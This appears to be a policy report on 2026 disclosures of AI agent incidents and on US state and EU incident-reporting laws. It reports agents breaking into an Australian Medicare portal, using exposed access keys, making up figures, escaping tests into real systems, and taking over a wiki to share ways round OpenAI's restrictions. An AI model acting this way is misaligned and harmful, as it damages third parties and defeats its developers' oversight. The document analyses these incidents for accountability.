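Attorney General Rob Bonta, who could ask questions that the outside investigators couldn't, announced an inquiry in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

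According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 such incidents public by the time Bonta sued. If both figures are right, the public had not heard about at least 53 of them. Not all the incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, such as an agent looking something up online when it was supposed to stay offline. No court has tested the allegations.

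These other incidents are a stronger reason for mandatory reporting than the breach itself. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its own part secret. When an agent escapes and no victim notices, the developer may be the only one who knows. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, though other developers may have had them too. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

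OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). This objection has some merit, because a developer that investigates its agents carefully and counts 80 failures gives the state more to use against it than one that never investigates. A legal duty to report would reduce this unfairness only if it also gave companies a reason to look for failures, for instance by requiring them to monitor their agents.

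Bonta brought his two claims under the state's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law can also cover business practices that break other statutes. The older laws probably suited him better because they let him ask for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and for the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The unfair-competition penalty is only $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The state could ask for much more by counting each misleading statement, or each person it reached, as a separate violation.

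### Proposals to widen the duty

After the breach, OpenAI's leaders publicly called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. They had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Their new position may well be sincere, but it also serves the company's interests. OpenAI has already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure, and a broader disclosure duty would make its competitors reveal their failures too.

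On September 18, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. He asked them how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable and how to require outside evaluators and emergency shutdown mechanisms. SB 1047 had contained versions of the evaluator and shutdown requirements.

The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. It recommends requiring developers to report more types of incidents and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

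Widening the definition matters more than shortening the deadline. If Cal OES's reading is right, a 48-hour limit would have made no difference to the Hugging Face breach under the current definition. With a wider definition and the existing 15-day limit, the state would have received regular reports about escaping agents, possibly including some from before July. A short deadline helps most when an attack is still happening and the authorities can warn other potential victims.

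A wider definition would also create a lot of work for Cal OES. If one developer has had more than 80 losses of control, the industry could file hundreds of reports a year, many of them about minor events. Lawmakers could limit immediate reports to cases where an agent gains unauthorized access to someone else's system or interferes with the developer's monitoring, and let developers list the rest in the quarterly summaries they already send.

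The report's proposed independent verification might do more to reveal skipped safety checks. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed organizations would assess developers continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator could then learn that a company had skipped a required test even if skipping it had harmed nobody. This depends on verifiers being willing to report findings that the companies they inspect dislike. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them.

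Under the recommendations, if the state ordered a developer to shut down a model because of an imminent catastrophic threat, Cal OES would have to investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

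*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a similar view of incident reporting. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that policymakers can use to write better laws. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. They conclude that California must ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government", and they treat how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. One of the writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, so the group knows the subject well but isn't entirely independent.

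If SB 53 exists to generate evidence, as that description suggests, it should have given the state an account of the most alarming loss of control so far, whether or not anyone was injured. Instead, California got much of its information from a company's blog posts, a restricted outside investigation and subpoenas.

The state's recommendations are not binding, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to enact them. Lawmakers could introduce bills from December 7, 2026. Wiener won't be there to write them because voters elected him to Congress in November. But Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

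## The Medicare portal breach and other delayed disclosures

No law required OpenAI to disclose that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, so the company decided when to disclose it. It told the government 84 days after the break-in, having known for about 30 of those days. Other developers disclosed similar incidents in 2026, mostly months afterward, and outsiders exposed some of them first.

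### What the agent did

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal.

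The agent found it could make the portal's server run commands without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

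Marles also said the agents' visits to three other government sites seemed entirely normal. OpenAI later gave a less reassuring account, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces. In Victoria, its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the agents should have been able to see the results.

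### Where the 84 days went

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery of the Medicare breach to August 11, 54 days after the break-in. OpenAI waited another 30 days before notifying anyone in Australia.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the second period, between discovery and disclosure. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, Australia would have heard after 69 days (54 + 15), and under the 48-hour limit that California's officials now recommend, after 56 days. To shorten the first period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once.

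The notice arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 as an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, 35 days after OpenAI learned of the flaw. During those weeks, a human attacker could have used the same flaw.

The Australian government was slow too. Its officials rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office learned of it only on September 19. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, two weeks after the email, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also ordered an investigation into why government systems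 had missed the intrusion.

### "Not good enough"

OpenAI apologized on September 28, 2026, in *How we will do better for Australia*. On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have informed those affected much sooner. He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to give partial information early.

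The notice was inaccurate even after a month of checking. The September 10 email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI's apology listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Investigators often correct their first findings, but this error matters because stolen credentials can let an intruder return. It also weakens the excuse for waiting, since the notice was both late and wrong. Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice followed by corrections, which would have served the agency better.

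Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company had by then informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. OpenAI deserves credit for this search, which no known law required.

Most of the detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23, at a senator's request.

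### Whether Australian law already required notice

Australian privacy law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. The Privacy Act requires an organization to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when someone gains unauthorized access to personal information it holds, if serious harm is likely. An organization that suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. Services Australia held the data, so any duty to notify would have been the agency's, and nobody has found evidence that the AI agent reached personal information. The agency might not have acted quickly either. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

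The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act sets much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical assets, such as power grids and major hospitals, must report the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72. A statistics portal probably would not qualify. Even if it did, the Act would put the duty to report on the operator, not on the company whose agent broke in. According to the minister's briefing, the breach had no regulatory implications.

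Criminal law may apply, since Australia prohibits computer intrusions. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but no conclusion appears to have been announced. A prosecution could be difficult because nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in. A law against hacking also punishes the intrusion without requiring the intruder to report it.

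Legislators wrote these laws assuming that the victim would find the breach and that the attacker would be a criminal who would never report it. An AI agent that causes a breach may belong to a law-abiding company that knows about the breach before the victim does. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a requirement. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

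### How long other disclosures took

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, and Google confirmed this in September after a press report. Anthropic's dates suggest that its breaches came first, but the Ukrainian news site Bzh says the Gemini incident is considered the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself. Late disclosure is partly to blame for the confusion.

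Meta disclosed in August that its agents had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

In the German case, OpenAI's agents turned a nearly abandoned wiki for software developers into a message board, where they exchanged answers to timed research tasks and tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. When a moderator began deleting the posts in June, the agents created backup pages.

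The table compares these cases with the Medicare breach.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Publication | Days until publication | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 | September 24 | 98 from the event, 44 from discovery | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 | 91 to 120 from the earliest event | Anthropic |
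| Google, three companies | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown | At least 93 from the event | The press, then Google |
| Meta, outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | Meta |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May 24 | Probably by June 21 | Unknown | September 4 | 103 from the first post, 75 from probable discovery | Outside researchers and Reuters |

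The June 21 date is inferred from activity on the wiki. Visitors using addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared that day, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers took this as evidence that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a syndicated copy of the Reuters story, says only that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before September 4.

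The Medicare breach is the only case with a known date in every column. For Anthropic, Google and Meta, outsiders can't tell whether staff were slow to notice the break-ins or slow to disclose them. SB 53 would not have filled in the missing dates, since Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki because it treated misaligned behaviour, in which a model does things its developer didn't intend, largely as a research question to write up in technical publications. It said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the attack compromised computer systems. This distinction is understandable inside a research company, but it meant that whether the public heard about a failure depended on which department handled it.

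### OpenAI's own deadlines

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six more incidents. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and investigators assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for the most complex ones.

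The worst incidents will usually end up on the complex track. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have belonged there and that the track is particularly meant for cases involving third parties. The Medicare breach also involved a third party, so under these rules OpenAI could have taken just as long to publish it.

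The six reports show how slow the old practice was. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered one incident on August 9, 38 days before publication, another on July 9, 69 days before, and others on May 25, 114 days before. In one of the May cases, a model looking for a California county's earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures, and made them up. OpenAI conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before publication.

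### What Alphabet and Meta had to tell investors

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta were the only developers in the table that were publicly listed at the time of these events. Neither appears to have filed a Form 8-K about its incident. They probably didn't have to, because the form's cybersecurity item covers attacks on a company's own systems, and the cost of compensating a few victims would be immaterial for companies of this size.

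Alphabet's quarterly reports are a more plausible source of liability. If Google's managers knew about the May break-ins when Alphabet filed its next quarterly report, and that report described rogue AI behaviour only as a possibility, shareholders could make a similar argument. They would need to find out when Google discovered the break-ins, which isn't public, and persuade a court that they were material.

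If a developer is slow to notify a publicly traded company of a break-in, the company may also be late in telling its own investors, because it can't assess one it doesn't know about.

### Would mandatory reporting discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues for narrow mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates compulsory reports to an authority from the voluntary exchange of warnings among developers, researchers and governments. Voluntary exchange depends on trust, and a developer will rationally tell other companies less about near misses if doing so can expose it to regulatory trouble. The Forum therefore wants near misses to go mainly through voluntary channels. It adds that vague definitions would overwhelm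 regulators with trivial reports, and that short deadlines would make reports unreliable.

The premise about incentives is sound. Airlines and hospitals have seen this problem, and OpenAI may have too. Four people told Reuters that some of the company's investigators wanted to look more widely at agents' behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged the investigation. If the account is right, fear of legal consequences was already limiting what the company learned, even without a broad duty to report.

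The 2026 delays, though, weaken the case for relying on voluntary sharing and narrow mandatory rules. The Forum's members had signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, and the main mandatory rule in the United States, SB 53, was as narrow as the Forum could reasonably want. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete security improvements, but its brief gives no examples. Members may have told one another about some of these incidents, but that wouldn't have helped Services Australia or the wiki's moderator, because the pilot covered only member companies and the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI".

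The delays in the table come only from incidents that somebody disclosed. Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point to the Medicare case, where goodwill eventually worked, but nobody can count the incidents that developers kept quiet about or never looked for. A developer that has ten incidents, publishes five after 30 days each and hides the rest would have an average delay of 30 days. If it published the other five after 100 days each, its average would rise to 65 days, although the public would know of twice as many incidents. For the same reason, nobody can measure whether a new law has reduced voluntary sharing without knowing how many near misses companies could have shared.

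Lawmakers could answer the Forum's complaint about vague definitions by setting concrete thresholds, which the Forum asks for in its own brief. One such threshold would be unauthorized access by a developer's AI to someone else's system, which would have covered the Medicare breach and the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. The wiki is a harder case, because it accepted edits from anyone and OpenAI disputes that its agents tried to hack it. The number of reports would be manageable. OpenAI's enormous search had led it to notify just over 100 organizations worldwide by October, while Services Australia alone recorded 11,413 privacy incidents in 2024–25. To preserve companies' incentive to search for incidents, lawmakers could penalize late reports but bar regulators from using timely reports as evidence against the companies that filed them.

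## The New York and Illinois laws

From January 1, 2027, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York or Illinois, compared with 15 days in California. But both states copied California's definition of an incident, so they will mostly hear about failures that have already hurt somebody. New York's legislature passed a much broader definition in June 2025 but later gave it up. Illinois added a yearly audit, which could reveal a skipped safety check even if nothing went wrong afterwards.

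### The bill New York passed first

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They would have had to report each "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. A "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, counted as an incident. Several lesser events, such as the theft of a model's weights, also counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

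The bill therefore covered near misses. Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said companies would have to disclose incidents such as a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model or a model behaving dangerously, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*.

It might also have covered some safety-process failures, because one of the lesser events was "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". A mandatory test before release is an administrative control, so a developer whose staff skipped one might have had to report it to the state. The developer's lawyers would have replied that a skipped test gives no evidence about the model.

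Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the bill's main provisions. The table compares the original definition with the one in the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

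| Event | June 2025 bill | Law from January 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Kept, with a lower casualty threshold |
| A model acts on its own | Reportable if no user asked for the behaviour and it shows increased risk | Reportable if loss of control causes death or injury | Narrowed |
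| Theft or escape of weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable if unauthorized access or theft results in death or injury | Narrowed |
| Failed controls | Reportable if the failure is critical and shows increased risk | Reportable if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls and so shows increased risk | Mostly dropped |
| Unauthorized use of a model | Reportable if it shows increased risk | No equivalent | Dropped |

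Hochul's wish to match California explains the changes better than her concern about specificity. She said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Her concern was reasonable, since "unauthorized use of a frontier model" could describe somebody borrowing a colleague's password, and only the condition about increased risk would have kept such cases out. But it can't explain all the changes, because the amended law still requires judging whether a deceptive model has demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is about as hard to measure. Under the amendments, the theft of a dangerous model, one of Gounardes's own examples, is no longer reportable unless somebody gets hurt.

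The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Only large frontier developers face these penalties, although smaller ones must also report incidents. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can be liable, but, as in California, it doesn't have to report the breach.

### One break-in under both definitions

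Suppose a developer with a laboratory in New York asks a model to attack a simulated network. The model instead gets onto the internet, enters a freight company's network and copies some files. Engineers then stop it, and nobody is hurt.

Under the June 2025 bill, the developer would probably have had to report the break-in, because the controls meant to contain the model failed. The model also did something that no user had requested, though the developer might argue that its testers had asked for an attack and the model only chose the wrong target. The state would still have to show that the break-in was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It could probably do so, since the bill's definition of critical harm included harm from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

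Under the amended law, the developer probably wouldn't have to report anything, because its loss of control of the model caused no injury and nobody stole the weights. If the model had faked its logs to hide the intrusion, the developer would face the same argument about deception as OpenAI did over Hugging Face.

The laboratory's location matters because both versions of New York's law apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that builds and tests an unreleased model entirely in California could argue that the law doesn't cover the model, even if it breaks into a Manhattan company's computer systems.

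The amendment also changed the effective date. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. If Hochul had signed it in December 2025 without an agreement to amend it, it would have been in force by late March 2026, almost four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had difficulty avoiding a report, at least about any models involved that New Yorkers could use.

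### What starts the 72 hours

New York's reporting period starts either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger is meant to stop a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its conclusion, as it can under the SEC's cybersecurity rule.

Suppose a model disables a factory's safety system and a worker is injured. The developer's engineers see the evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, but its lawyers don't formally conclude that this was a critical safety incident until 5 p.m. on Friday. The report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday if the reporting period starts when the engineers see the evidence, or at 5 p.m. the following Monday if it starts when the lawyers reach their conclusion.

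The statute joins the two starting points with "or", so a company might claim it can choose the later one. Hochul's announcement mentioned only the determination, but Gounardes said that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. His reading makes more sense, because the second starting point would otherwise have almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

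### The new office and its powers

The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from the state's public records law. DIGIT may share them with other authorities and, from 2028, must publish anonymized information about the reports each year.

DIGIT can also write regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power that Cal OES doesn't have. It could try to use this power to require reports of near misses. A developer might argue that an agency can't restore by regulation what the legislature took out, but the wording is broad enough for DIGIT to contest this.

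New York's preparations so far have been more modest. In September 2026 Hochul named Marc Gilman to help run the law, and the state opened its registration portal in November. The department has also issued guidance that large developers' summaries of risks from internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

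New York is also setting up a center at Binghamton University to test advanced models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it would have trouble finding a failure that happened in a company's internal test.

### What developers must reveal about their owners

Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did at any time in the previous five years, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more.

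The state learns from this who has a large financial interest in a developer, but very little about leadership conflicts. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation would be on the list, but Altman probably wouldn't, since he has no direct stake in the company. His stake in Helion wouldn't appear either, because the rule covers ownership of the developer, not its executives' other investments.

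The rule adds almost nothing for listed companies, since SEC filings already identify large holders of voting stock. SpaceX might have to name Musk, who controls most of the votes, but the statute refers to a 50% "interest" and does not specify whether that includes voting power.

New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to file or to correct false information. Over a year, that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company in this category. Losing the right to operate in New York would be far more serious, but a state spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

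### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It uses the same thresholds for frontier and large frontier developers as California and New York, and covers the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers must report these incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Large developers must also disclose their owners and renew that statement every year. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, lists the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

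The freight company break-in would therefore probably go unreported in Illinois as well. But from January 1, 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they did. In New York, neither the June 2025 bill nor the amended law requires yearly audits, although some accounts, including Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, say the law does.

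An incident report depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. An auditor can instead look for evidence that the developer did what it promised. Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it, but staff skip the test for a model released in March 2028. If nobody misuses the model, there is no incident to report, but an auditor could still find that the test was skipped.

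1. In January 2029 the auditor lists the models released in the past year and asks for each one's test results, with dates and approvals.
2. The results for the March model are dated April.
3. The auditor asks staff why, and describes the lapse in its report as a material deviation, with their explanation and a recommendation.
4. The developer receives the report on March 1, 2029, and must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

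The state and the public would learn of the skipped test about a year late, whereas under the incident rules they would never have learned of it. The disclosure would come too late to stop the release, but staff who expect an audit may be less willing to skip the test.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. Such an assessment might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. The auditor must disclose its methods, the kinds of information it reviewed and its own conflicts of interest, but it does not have to disclose those of the developer's executives.

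### Who sees the auditor's findings

The auditor gives its report to the developer. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it can't remove material because it is embarrassing. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version on the same grounds. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to warn the state directly, even about a serious lapse.

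The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. It also has discretion, because it only has to report "material" deviations. The developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict its note-taking.

The audit also does not directly cover the duty to report incidents. It checks compliance with the part of the law on frameworks and public statements, and the reporting duty is in a different part. An auditor who found an unreported incident would have to treat it as a failure to follow the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

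A vague framework would give the Illinois auditor little to check. New York's law may help, because it requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail", while Illinois's requires only a description. A developer that publishes one framework for the whole country would have to meet New York's standard, and the Illinois auditor could hold it to those details.

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Unlike Illinois's law, neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, but MLex (2026) describes them as groundwork for future audit requirements.

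### The case against separate state rules

Critics of these laws argue that AI developers shouldn't have to follow different safety rules in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard" because of its 72-hour deadline. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". States that resist risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology.

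Cost is a fairly weak objection for companies of this size. An incident report needs only a date, a short description and an explanation of why the event qualifies. Large developers must also share the cost of running New York's office, which has a budget of $10.4 million, according to the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua. That is about 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and several much richer companies will split the bill. Audits will probably cost more, but only Illinois requires them.

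The deadlines differ but do not conflict, since a developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form "a de facto national compliance standard".

That uniformity may not last. If California widens its definition of an incident, as its officials have recommended, and the other states don't follow, a developer might have to report an escaped agent to California but not to New York or Illinois. But uniformity has also had a drawback, because New York gave up its rule on near misses to achieve it, and now none of the three states has one.

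The argument for federal primacy is better. A model that escapes in San Francisco can attack a company anywhere, and state emergency agencies have less access than the federal government to intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons. It would make more sense for one national authority to receive these reports and warn likely victims. But blocking the New York and Illinois laws would not create such a system, and Congress had not created one when the states acted.

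Both states have also planned for possible federal rules. New York's office may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting requirement by following federal rules that are at least equivalent, as long as they send the state a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

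## The European Union's serious-incident rules

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and it can fine them far more than any of the three US states can. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to both private and listed companies. But the Act counts an incident as serious only if it has caused harm, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers a model that breaks out of its test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the European Commission about some of their 2026 incidents, but the Commission learned of others from the press.

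### What Article 55 requires

The duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many different tasks and are among the most capable models available. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

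Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- A person's death, or serious harm to a person's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is wider than SB 53's in some ways. It covers serious property damage even when the damage is far below $1 billion, and it covers a single death that a model caused indirectly, such as through bad advice that somebody followed.

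The definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models awkwardly. It refers to an AI system, meaning something people can use, such as a chatbot, whereas Article 55 regulates the model inside it. OpenAI's agents were models connected to tools, so they probably count as systems. But if someone steals a copy of a model's weights, no system has malfunctioned, at least until somebody runs the copy. The definition also leaves out near misses and skipped safety checks, because neither has led to harm.

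Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. I think the breach is a borderline case. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models isn't obviously critical infrastructure. The agents compromised a company's servers, which could count as serious harm to property, but they seem to have done little lasting damage. If they had taken Europeans' personal data, the fundamental-rights category would have fitted better, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right.

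### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how many days "without undue delay" allows. In July 2025, the Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts. It sets a different deadline for each kind of harm for companies that sign it. The examples in the table are invented.

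| What the incident led to | Example | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An agent disables part of a power grid | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | An agent breaks into a hospital's network | 5 days |
| Death | A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | 10 days |
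| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | A model gives advice that leaves a user badly injured | 15 days |

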